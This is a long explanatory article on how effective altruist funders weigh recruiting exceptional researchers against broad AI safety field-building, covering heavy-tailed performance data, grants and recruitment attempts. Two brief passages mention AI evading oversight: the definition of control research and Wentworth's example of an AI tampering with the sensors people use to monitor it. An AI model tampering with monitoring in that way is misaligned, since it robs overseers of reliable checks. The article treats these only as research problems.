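# Exceptional researchers or a larger field: the effective altruist debate on AI safety talent

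## What the debate is about and who takes part

Effective altruists who fund AI safety disagree about how to spend money on people. They can put hundreds of newcomers through introductory courses and fellowships, some of whom will stay and do useful work, or spend the same sum on finding a handful of exceptional researchers and persuading them to change fields. The case for seeking out exceptional researchers starts from the claim, which effective altruists have made for over a decade, that a few people produce most of the results in research and similar work. Many who favour broad programmes also accept this claim but disagree, for the most part, about what follows from it.

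Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, supports both efforts to recruit exceptional researchers and efforts to enlarge the field. In 2026 it approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, reported that September in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the decision took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving also funds BlueDot Impact, which runs large introductory courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people with a team of seven, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

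Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its best-known careers adviser is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Much of the argument over talent has taken place on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion board, and on LessWrong, an older site that grew up around the study of rational thinking. Lightcone Infrastructure runs both LessWrong and the donor platform Lightcone Commons. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and long-standing contributor to the Forum, observes that most of LessWrong's current activity is about AI, and finds it natural that senior effective altruists who prioritise AI would hold their discussions there.

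80,000 Hours uses "AI safety" for any work that reduces catastrophic risk from AI, technical or not. Technical researchers study how to train AI systems that do what their developers intend (alignment), examine the insides of models to learn why they behave as they do (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them (control). Others draft policy or advise governments. All of this is direct work. Field-building, which Coefficient Giving calls capacity-building, means recruiting, training and connecting the people who do direct work. A researcher who leaves a laboratory to run a fellowship moves from direct work to field-building.

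### Heavy tails and lottery tickets

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a small share of people or projects accounts for a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so the departure of one billionaire can noticeably lower a city's average. Height is not, because the tallest adult in a city is perhaps a third taller than the average, which would hardly change if that person moved away.

Height roughly follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, because many small influences add together. When many independent factors multiply instead, the result follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose a researcher's output is the product of six factors, such as judgement, persistence and choice of problem. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague on all six will produce about 11 times as much, since 1.5 to the sixth power is about 11.4.

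Heavy-tailed distributions can differ greatly in how unequal they are, though. In a log-normal distribution, the inequality depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. At σ = 1, the top 1 per cent of people account for about 9 per cent of the total, and at σ = 2 for about 37 per cent. A funder would learn much more from knowing which of these values describes research than from knowing only that the distribution is heavy-tailed.

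The idea was already making some people unhappy by 2015. In *Log-normal lamentations*, Lewis (2015) described its effect on people who were good at their work but not outstanding. He tried to do good by donating part of his salary, and was proud of having given about £15,000 by then. But several people he knew in better-paid work had often given around ten times as much, and he thought his contributions might be "little more than a rounding error" beside theirs. He supposed, without offering data, that incomes, academic citations and the results of charitable projects commonly follow a log-normal distribution, or perhaps a Pareto distribution, which has an even heavier tail.

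Donations add up. If a richer friend pays to treat a thousand times as many children for worms, the treatments Lewis paid for are worth as much as before. He suspected that research might be different. Suppose he was working on a malaria vaccine when "Sally the super scientist" and her group discovered one without his help. His work might have been extremely valuable when he started, but it would lose that value after Sally's breakthrough, "in the same way a lottery ticket loses value after the draw".

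The whole debate relies on the distinction between ex ante and ex post performance. Ex ante performance is what an observer could expect of people beforehand, given the information available. Ex post performance is what people turn out to have achieved, luck included. The two differ as much as possible in a lottery, where every ticket is worth the same before the draw and one holds nearly all the value afterward. The fact that a few scientists made most of the discoveries is compatible both with research working like a lottery and with the eventual winners being visibly better beforehand. Looking for great scientists is worthwhile in the second case, but if research works like a lottery, a funder has no reason to look for them and will do as well by funding many scientists.

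Lewis pointed out that trying to become an academic, an entrepreneur or a politician may be well worth it even though most attempts fail, but that most of those who fail will find little consolation in having chosen sensibly, because rewards depend on results. Being among very talented peers made the discouragement worse. He remembered an intern house whose residents included the students who had come top in philosophy at Cambridge, Yale and Princeton. In such a group, a person far above the general average can feel mediocre, and because results are heavy-tailed, a modest gap in ability becomes a huge gap in results. The only solution Lewis offered was to care less about status and more about the good done. One reader of the Forum version, who had felt the same discouragement, replied by pointing others to a self-help group for effective altruists.

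### The main funder and the size of the field

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name as part of a plan to advise many more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion and had funded AI safety since 2015. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that its giving across all causes, including malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare, passed $1 billion in 2025, with over $200 million of that from donors other than Good Ventures.

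A fast-growing share of Coefficient Giving's funding now goes to AI. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longview Philanthropy, another of the larger funders, directed about $60 million to the field in 2025.

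At Coefficient Giving, a capacity-building team of 11, about a third of the AI grantmaking staff, handles much of the field-building. It gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team covers global catastrophic risks in general, though now mostly AI, so some of that sum may fall outside the $351 million. Its best-known grantees include BlueDot Impact; MATS, a selective fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors; Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley; university groups; and 80,000 Hours itself. Other teams pay for direct work. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research.

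The people in this debate often fund, employ or advise one another. 80,000 Hours recommends field-building as a career, does field-building itself, and receives money from Coefficient Giving for that work. Its guide thanks Asya Bergal, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, for comments on a draft. Many of the figures for what field-building achieves come from organisations with a stake in the answer, though this does not make the arguments wrong.

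Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its giving. Its grantmakers find that headhunting a founder for a new project takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or assessing an application, so the size of a grant does not show how much work went into finding an exceptional person. The funder is now searching for founders more often. Its *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, is a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations, and it was still inviting applications in November.

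Funding for AI safety may grow. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, published in November 2026. It is unclear how much of this will reach the field, or when.

The field this money supports is still small. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The first figure comes from its co-founder Benjamin Todd and the second from Stephen McAleese, who estimated that there were about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and related areas.

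McAleese estimated the staff of organisations known for AI safety, a method that misses many academics and counts some people who mainly do other things. Readers with inside knowledge told him that some of his figures were too low and others too high. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 he listed, and perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant at a Cambridge centre where he counted 25 people. Errors of that size could change the total by hundreds, but they could not explain an increase from a few dozen to a thousand, so the field has grown even if the current number is rough.

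Training has also grown. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that around 2,000 AI safety research fellows will train in 2026, along with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. A fellowship may last only a few months, and not every fellow stays in the field. Still, the field is on course to train about twice as many people in one year as it employed in 2025.

### Where the two sides part

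Those who favour concentrating on exceptional people argue that if the best researcher contributes as much as hundreds of ordinary ones, a programme that adds ordinary researchers barely changes the total. A funder should therefore be willing to devote a great deal of money and attention to the rare person who could change it. Newcomers also need supervision, and 80,000 Hours itself says that AI safety has many early-career people and few seasoned managers, so a large intake may take up the time of the researchers whose work matters most. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has defended a version of this view.

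The opposing side relies on the multiplier argument that bringing one equally able person into the field is worth more than the direct work given up to do it, because the recruit may contribute for a whole career and the recruiting may take only weeks. Its supporters can add that outstanding researchers were once unknown beginners, so a broad programme is also a way of finding them. 80,000 Hours argues that because top performers are considerably more productive than their peers, the field gains disproportionately from anyone who helps highly skilled people get involved. Bergal goes further and thinks that many recent hires at research and policy organisations would do more good building capacity.

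Some invented numbers make it easier to see what would settle the matter. Suppose a sum of money can either train 100 people or buy a one-in-ten chance of recruiting one exceptional researcher. The search is the better use only if that researcher would contribute more than 1,000 times as much as the average trainee. Whether this is plausible depends on three things:

- **How unequal is people's output?** A ratio of 1,000 may be absurd or merely optimistic, depending on the shape of the tail. The average trainee is also a higher bar than the typical one, because the average includes any stars the course happens to produce. Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence on this for effective altruists.
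- **Can anyone recognise the best people beforehand, and will they come?** One in ten was a guess. At one in a hundred, the exceptional researcher would have to be worth 10,000 trainees.
- **What do additional people add, and what do they cost?** The relevant quantity is the counterfactual effect, the difference a programme made compared with what its participants would have done without it. If 90 of the 100 trainees would have entered the field anyway, the required ratio falls from 1,000 to 100, and if newcomers use up more of their mentors' time than their own work is worth, training them does harm. The same discount applies to the exceptional researcher, who might also have joined unprompted.

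## How unequal performance is and how well it can be predicted

In 2021, Max Daniel, who now works at Coefficient Giving, and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours tried to find out how much performance differs between people in the same job and how much of that difference could be predicted. Their *How much does performance differ between people?* informally surveys research in economics, psychology and the study of science. They did not try to be comprehensive, and they advised readers to check any number before relying heavily on it.

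Their main way of comparing jobs was to ask what share of all output comes from the top 1 per cent of people. These are some of the figures they collected or calculated:

| Measure | Share of the top 1% | Person at the 99th percentile, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Equity of founders backed by the startup investor Y Combinator | over 80% | – |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% | 26 times |
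| Income worldwide, 2005 | 21% | 15 to 19 times |
| Career citations of physicists | 7.2% | 7.5 times |
| Career papers of the same physicists | 4.0% | 3.8 times |
| Output in "medium-complexity" jobs, such as cook | 3.7% | 1.7 times |
| Output in "low-complexity" jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% | 1.4 times |

The shares of output given for the top 1 per cent of cooks and mail carriers appear to be twice as high as they should be. In the same tables, a cook at the 99th percentile produces 1.7 times as much as the median cook, and the best cook in 10,000 only 2.2 times as much, so the top 1 per cent cannot account for much more than 2 per cent of the output. Recalculating from the spread that Daniel and Todd give for these jobs yields about 1.8 per cent for cooks and 1.5 per cent for mail carriers. Todd's later summary, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, repeats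 the higher range as 3–4 per cent.

The error weakens Daniel and Todd's argument that a heavy tail may be barely heavier than a thin one. They compared the 3.7 per cent for cooks with the 4.0 per cent for physicists' papers, but the real gap is about twofold. They are still right on the more important point that, among the heavy-tailed measures alone, the top 1 per cent account for anything from 4 per cent to over 80 per cent.

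The rows also describe very different groups. The physicists all published for at least 20 years, which excludes anyone who left research after a few papers, and the writers all had bestsellers. Daniel and Todd noticed that tails tend to be heavier in more select groups, though they did not know how generally this holds.

People often call these distributions power laws. Under a power law, the number of people above a given level falls by the same factor each time the level doubles, which makes extreme outliers much more common than under a log-normal curve. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Daniel and Todd cite a 2009 paper in which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 data sets that earlier researchers had described as power laws. They ruled out a power law in seven. In 16 of the others, a different curve, such as a log-normal, fitted about as well, which left one clear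 case. Todd thinks log-normal curves usually fit better, if anything.

Different curves give similar estimates within the range of the data but very different ones beyond it. There are only a few thousand effective altruists, so even perfect measurements of what each had achieved would be little help in estimating what a one-in-a-million person could do. A funder hoping for a researcher worth 1,000 average trainees is relying on a part of the curve that nobody has measured. As a rough comparison, in the model behind the figures for physicists, even a one-in-10,000 physicist receives only about 25 times as many citations as the median physicist. Citations may badly understate what a breakthrough is worth, but they don't support a factor of 1,000.

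### Where heavy tails come from

Effective altruists usually explain heavy tails by saying that the traits behind performance multiply. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper takes eight separate abilities, from thinking of a good problem to persisting with revisions, and that these multiply. But multiplying a few traits adds little inequality if each varies only modestly. A commenter on the EA Forum simulated the product of two traits that vary as much as IQ scores do, and the top 1 per cent held only 1.6 per cent of the total. Six such traits, if independent, would give about 2.6 per cent, and it would take around 170 to reach σ = 2. Fewer would be enough if the traits are correlated, as mental abilities tend to be. It is also unclear how often traits multiply. Daniel and Todd cite a 2017 meta-analysis that supported adding them instead,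 though most of the data in that debate come from ordinary jobs.

The economist Michael Kremer used the term "o-ring production" for tasks with many steps in which one failure ruins the whole. He named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time will complete 60 per cent of projects, while someone who manages 80 per cent on each step will complete 11 per cent. Careful selection is especially useful for such tasks because a visible difference in reliability becomes a much larger difference in results. Kremer's model also implies that total output is highest when the most able people work together, which is an argument for gathering strong researchers in one institute.

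In winner-takes-all markets, small differences in performance can produce large differences in earnings. Hardly anyone buys the tenth-best economics textbook, so the author of the best one may earn a hundred times as much for a slightly better book. A publisher should therefore search hard for that author. A philanthropist who wants students to learn economics has much less reason to, because the students gain only the difference between the best book and the next. Lewis had a similar worry about the malaria vaccine, since if Sally would have found it a month later anyway, finding it first only makes it available a month sooner.

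Early success can also make later success more likely, because a researcher whose first paper does well gets grants and collaborators that improve the next one. If this feedback produces the tail of very high performers, a funder may do more by providing early help than by searching for people who are already ahead. Daniel and Todd point out, however, that feedback sometimes favours abler people disproportionately, in which case modest differences visible at age 20 could grow into large, predictable ones by 40.

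The last factor is luck, as in Lewis's lottery. Daniel and Todd use some algebra to separate luck from the rest. Suppose that output is Y = X × L, where X is something a selector can measure and L is everything else, independent of X. The expected output of a person with a given X is then X multiplied by the average of L, so predicted output is exactly as heavy-tailed as X. If X is intelligence, which follows a bell curve, and L is heavy-tailed luck, a few people will produce most of the results. Intelligence will predict output, but the predictions will follow a bell curve. A correlation between a trait and success is therefore not enough to justify an expensive search for the people who have the most of that trait.

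Daniel and Todd still guessed that predicted performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work. If performance is the product of 100 factors and a selector can measure 50 of them, the product of those 50 will be heavy-tailed too. They called this conclusion "debatable rather than conclusively established" and said doing the review had made them slightly less confident of it.

### What predicts good science

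Todd considers science the clearest case of output that is both heavy-tailed and partly predictable, and he relies on two studies. One of them, *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. The average score was 16, so a contestant with full marks could expect roughly twice the publications and three times the citations of an average one.

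This effect is real, even in a group that was already extremely select, but it implies only a modest concentration of citations among the top scorers. One standard deviation in score, 11 points, corresponds to about 60 per cent more citations. If scores followed a bell curve, the top 1 per cent of contestants by score would be expected to receive only about 3 per cent of the citations.

The score matters much more for the rarest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule found that a gold medallist with a doctorate in mathematics was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best departments. Daniel and Todd, using an earlier draft, quoted "two order of magnitudes". Only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal, so the ratio is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A list of gold medallists would therefore be a good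 place to start looking for the next great mathematician.

Such a search should also include people who did not go on to do well. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule could not tell whether this was due to worse universities, a need to earn money or other reasons. They also stress that many good mathematicians never did well in contests.

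In the second study, *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate ability from luck. They analysed the careers of 2,887 physicists and found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had made him retire.

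Although timing was random, some physicists' papers were cited more on average throughout their careers, and a model that drew every paper's citations from the same distribution did not fit the data. Sinatra and colleagues instead modelled each paper's citations as Q × p, where p is luck, drawn afresh for every paper, and Q is a personal factor that stays constant over a career. For 95 per cent of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q changed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the same model to creative work more broadly, with similar results.

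Luck is the main influence on how many citations a single paper gets, but it largely averages out over a career, so differences in Q and in the number of papers explain most of the differences in total citations. But Q itself is not very unequal. Daniel and Todd calculate that the top 1 per cent of these physicists hold about 3 per cent of the total Q, and that a physicist at the 99th percentile has a Q 2.9 times the median.

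Q helps to forecast careers. Using a physicist's first 20 papers, Sinatra and colleagues forecast the h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) at 40 papers. The actual h-index fell within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71 per cent of physicists, compared with the roughly 95 per cent expected if the model had captured all the uncertainty. Early estimates of Q were also better than total citations at identifying future Nobel laureates, while the number of papers was barely better than chance. The study predicts how much others cite a researcher's papers, although Todd's summary describes it as predicting lifetime publications.

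A funder could not use this method to assess newcomers, because it counts citations ten years after publication. An estimate based on someone's first six years of work is not available until 16 years after they start. The 2,887 physicists were also survivors from a database of nearly 237,000. Q may not measure talent either, as Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected a scientist's university or field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that the pattern could arise without a talent factor, from an extended version of a model in which scientists cite papers at random and copy some of their references.

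### An illustration: how many people to admit

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that researchers' output is log-normal with σ = 2, which is much more unequal than the physicists' citations. A selector has some signal, such as a test or an interview, whose correlation with the logarithm of output is ρ. Predicted output is then also log-normal, but its σ is only ρ × 2. The share of all output that comes from the top fraction p of applicants, ranked by the signal, is

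1 − Φ(z − ρσ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and z is its (1 − p) quantile, about 2.33 for the top 1 per cent and 0.84 for the top 20 per cent. The expected output of the last person admitted, as a multiple of the average applicant's, is exp(ρσz − ρ²σ²/2).

| | Perfect signal (ρ = 1) | Moderate signal (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output from the top 1% by signal | 37% | 9% |
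| Output from the top 20% by signal | 88% | 56% |
| Last person admitted in the top 20%, compared with the average applicant | 0.73 times | 1.4 times |

Both columns assume the same inequality among researchers. If a place costs as much as an average applicant's output is worth, a programme with a perfect signal should admit 16 per cent of applicants, so admitting 20 per cent is too many. With the moderate signal it should admit 31 per cent, because many of the best people are further down the list and the selector cannot tell which they are.

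That changes when places are expensive. If each place costs ten times what an average applicant produces, the selector with the perfect signal should admit about 1 applicant in 64, and the one with the moderate signal only about 1 in 400, because hardly anyone looks good enough to justify the cost. A heavy tail alone is therefore not enough to determine how widely a funder should recruit, and poor prediction is an argument for breadth only where places are cheap. An online course can take people on weak evidence, but a fellowship that uses up a senior researcher's time may not be able to.

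On the same numbers, a researcher worth 1,000 average ones would be hard to find. At σ = 2, only about one person in 240,000 is that productive, and with the moderate signal, probably no one alive would look good enough for a selector to expect that much of them. A record of outstanding research is presumably a better signal than an interview, so this applies more to beginners than to established researchers.

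The real value of ρ is hard to estimate. Daniel and Todd report that two meta-analyses of largely the same data corrected for measurement problems differently, and so found correlations of 0.51 and 0.22 between tests of general mental ability and performance in ordinary jobs. If the lower figure applied here, the top 1 per cent by signal would produce only 3 per cent of the output.

### Objections to the review

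When Daniel and Todd posted their review on the EA Forum, the commenter who had simulated the two traits objected to the term "heavy-tailed". Mathematicians count every log-normal distribution as heavy-tailed, including one with σ = 0.1, in which the top 1 per cent hold 1.3 per cent of the total. The commenter kept seeing people argue that because abilities multiply, output must be log-normal, and that attracting the top 1 per cent is therefore vital. Daniel agreed with the mathematics and said he had revised the summary to discourage this inference, evidently without full success. He wanted to keep the term, since people also find "exponential growth" useful even though an exponential curve can look straight for a long time.

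Others complained that book sales and citations exaggerate differences in ability. One doubted that a funder should spend much more on the best scientist for getting 1,000 more citations, since the next-best scientist's work is probably not much worse. Daniel replied that the review had not attributed all differences in results to talent, and that popularity and quality are hard to separate, since even Nobel Prizes depend partly on popularity. He also argued that altruists should care about results more than most employers do, whatever produced them. That is a reason to measure results, but the critics seem right that citations are not a good measure of them. Recognition can depend on small differences in performance that matter little to the world, such as the 0.2 seconds without which Usain Bolt would have won far fewer medals.

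Daniel conceded more to a third objection, that predictability depends on the predictor as well as on the world. Anyone with a perfect simulation of the world in early November 2016 could have forecast the American election. Past citations predict future citations, but this is little evidence of how well a grantmaker can judge who will reduce the risk from AI. Daniel wished the review had discussed this. He added that ordinary measures may also understate differences in impact, for instance if founding a new field is harder than succeeding in an established one.

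Some evidence from outside science suggests that selectors can do better than chance. A Canadian programme rated inventions for a small fee, and many inventors went ahead despite a bad rating. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55 per cent succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. One sceptic in the discussion changed his mind when he saw these figures. However, they show only that the ratings helped predict whether an invention would succeed, not which successes would be enormous. Todd thought that investors can identify the best 1 to 5 per cent of startups, but that beyond this point the outcome is mostly luck.

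The 2024 Forum essay *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* raises a more fundamental objection, that impact does not belong to individuals. It argues that even an American president achieves little without Congress, officials and voters, and that if everyone who contributed received a share of the credit, nobody would be orders of magnitude ahead. It also warns that believing in a few exceptional people makes some people arrogant and others hopeless, and makes teaching or nursing look pointless.

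Commenters replied that some people can still do far more than others even if nobody does most of the work. One guessed that a president has about 100 times the impact of an average member of Congress. A funder also needs to know how much would change if a particular researcher joined, not how to divide the credit, and that change can differ greatly between two people who both depend on hundreds of others. The worry about morale remains valid whatever the true distribution is. The essay was originally titled "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals". Its author dropped that title within days and soon afterwards said that some of the conclusions had been too strong.

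### What employers said a hire was worth

For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours also asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much they would give up in donations to keep a recent hire for three years. The median for a junior hire was $250,000, and about a third of the leaders gave figures above $500,000. For senior hires, some gave figures above $10 million. The *2018 talent gaps survey* produced similar answers, and half of respondents said they would give up two suitable hires in two years' time in exchange for their latest one.

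Readers found it hard to reconcile these high estimates of recent hires' value with the organisations' slow hiring. Together, the organisations were hiring perhaps 30 to 50 people in a year and rejecting candidates who looked qualified. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours offered four explanations: the estimates might be wrong; people in the same role might differ greatly in productivity; the organisations might raise money so easily that they would lose little by giving up a donation; or keeping someone might spare them another round of hiring. 80,000 Hours still took the estimates as evidence that leaders valued their recent hires very highly.

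Of the four explanations, only the difference in productivity relates to a heavy tail. The survey asked about people whom an organisation had already found, chosen and begun to train. Losing such a person is expensive even if the runner-up would have been just as good.

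## Attempts to recruit exceptional researchers

Greg Colbourn, a contributor to the EA Forum, made the most literal case for concentration by proposing to pay the world's most capable people as much as it takes to recruit them. He drafted the proposal between November 2021 and November 2022 and published it as *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023). Someone like Terence Tao, the Fields Medallist mentioned most often in these discussions, would get about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Colbourn was open to contracts as short as three months and to sums as large as $1 billion. Unlike a prize, the money would not depend on results.

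Colbourn wanted to choose the fellows by asking leading alignment researchers whom they would put on a "dream team", and by looking at Fields Medals, Nobel Prizes and world rankings. Fellows would start with a two-week retreat, spending the first week reading and the second talking to alignment researchers. Those who became interested could then take a sabbatical. He thought the field was so young that a week's reading might be enough preparation.

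His case depends heavily on his view that a lone genius could solve alignment. He contrasted alignment with climate change, where many people would still have to build and install a new energy source after someone invented it. A proof about alignment might only need to convince a small group and be used in one system, the first to match human abilities. A single brilliant person is less valuable if alignment takes years of experiments on one model after another. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, another EA Forum post, argues that alignment will require this kind of experimental work, because basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical.

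Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to warn that AI could destroy humanity, doubted that money would work. In a comment that the LessWrong user P. quoted in 2022, he said that his institute would gladly pay Tao, but that his advisers always told him nobody can pay people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. Colbourn answered that few such people have ever had a really large offer, and that a mathematician with no taste for luxury could spend the money on scholarships or found an institute. There are some precedents. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left MIT for a hedge fund, and Huawei has recruited four Fields Medallists. But Colbourn acknowledged that the Huawei recruits still work on subjects close to their earlier research. Kumar is the better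 example, since his work at the hedge fund was presumably further from his earlier research.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection, which Colbourn quotes at length, was that celebrated geniuses mostly come from fields where people can quickly tell whether a result is right, and may do less well where nobody can. He thought they probably did not know where the real difficulties of alignment lie, so they could not tell good work from bad. The funders could not either unless Yudkowsky checked everything himself, which he said he lacked the stamina to do.

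The studies of Olympiad contestants and physicists do not settle this, because neither followed people into a new field. Colbourn replied that someone should at least try it. But if funders cannot judge alignment work, they would not know whether the experiment had succeeded. Letting established researchers pick the fellows helps only if those researchers agree on what good work looks like, and they often don't. Colbourn himself worried that fellows might produce clever research that everyone felt obliged to take seriously but that didn't reduce the risk, or that they might go on to build more powerful AI.

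By the time he published the proposal, he no longer thought it the best option. He had been about to post it in November 2022 when FTX collapsed. The cryptocurrency exchange had been a major source of effective altruist money, and talk of spending such sums seemed inappropriate. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then convinced him that too little time was left for the fellowship to be the main plan, and his first priority became a global moratorium on developing human-level AI. He still hoped that someone would run the fellowship, but none of the people and organisations he had approached privately would take it on.

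P. suggested a cheaper approach, emailing Tao. Readers of the draft email thought it sounded like an order and that Tao might take it for a crank letter. One warned that each clumsy approach would make Tao less patient with later ones, and suggested contacting him through people he knew. P. turned to other people after hearing that someone with a better chance would soon contact Tao. Another reader proposed a more likely candidate, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had already said that he might spend a year on alignment.

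### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who works on quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take for him to work on alignment. As he recounts in *OpenAI!* (2022), he told them that it wasn't mostly about money. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. His whole career, he said, had been one puzzle after another "nerd-sniping" him. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson took a year's leave to work for OpenAI, mostly from home, and kept 30 per cent of his time for his quantum research centre and students.

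Aaronson was probably one of the easiest eminent theorists to recruit, because he had a history with AI safety that most Fields Medallists lack. He had known about the AI risk community since about 2005, but had kept his distance because he could not see what anyone could usefully do. After GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, the worry seemed to him more like prudence than science fiction. His former student Paul Christiano had also begun to give the field a mathematical theory that Aaronson could imagine extending.

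Aaronson's one-year leave at OpenAI stretched to two. He wrote *Openness on OpenAI* (2024) near the end of it, when he was trying to get the company to deploy watermarking, which makes ChatGPT's text easier to identify without changing the user's experience. He had also found several open problems in complexity theory, including a class that comes up in both interpretability and the design of quantum computing experiments. By then Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited him, had both resigned, and OpenAI was splitting up their team. Aaronson planned to return to academia, move part of his research to AI safety theory and recruit students to work on it. He now thought that mostly avoiding the subject for 15 years had been "a huge mistake".

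Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a prominent French field-builder, doubts that Aaronson's work at OpenAI really helped AI safety. He thinks Aaronson applied familiar techniques to problems that suited them. Watermarking does seem more useful against spam and cheating than against a superhuman system that resists control. But Aaronson had said from the start that he also cared about near-term misuse, and in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023) he called his position "reform AI alignment" to distinguish it from the traditional one. Whether his two years at OpenAI were a success depends on which problems count. If he did go on to train students in AI safety, they may matter more than anything he wrote there.

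### Wentworth's selection model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, also wanted to recruit people of higher ability, but far more of them than Colbourn did. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) takes its main image from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. He uses "streetlighting" to mean working on problems because they are easy, not because they matter most. He assumes that most alignment researchers do this and tries to explain why.

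Wentworth imagines two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who both join MATS or get a short grant. Alice chooses "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she understands why this is hard, realises correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Wentworth thinks Bob makes no progress on anything that matters, but Bob carries on because he has small, tangible results. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see those results but can hardly measure whether his work improves humanity's chances.

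This could change a field quickly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 20 per cent of those on hard problems continue, compared with 80 per cent of those on easy ones. After two years, 2 people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems may be the right ones, but the process favours them either way.

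Other newcomers never get as far as Alice. Wentworth's third character, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without reliable sensors, but she sees no way to begin, so she goes back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards.

Wentworth blamed effective altruist student clubs, which he considered the main source of recruits. Their members were fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and he thought that people at that level cannot see how to start on the hard problems, whereas physicists, in his experience, tend to find a way in. He thought the work required roughly the skill of a "physics postdoc", but not the credential, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He later explained that he chose physicists as his example mainly because they know so much applied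 mathematics, which lets them notice when a problem resembles one they can already solve. He doubted that any training programme could replace years of technical study, and wanted the physicists to form a mostly separate community so that they would not pick up the field's habits.

Recruiting physicists would not by itself remove the pressure that drove Alice out. A physicist with nothing to show after three years would have just as much trouble getting another grant. More capable researchers help only if they make visible progress on hard problems before their money runs out. Otherwise, a funder has to support people for years without results and needs some way to know whom to trust. One commenter on the post pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to develop special relativity from his first inkling of it, and argued that a willingness to stay confused matters more than the kind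 of intelligence a physics postdoc has. Another replied that there may be many equally obsessed people who got nowhere.

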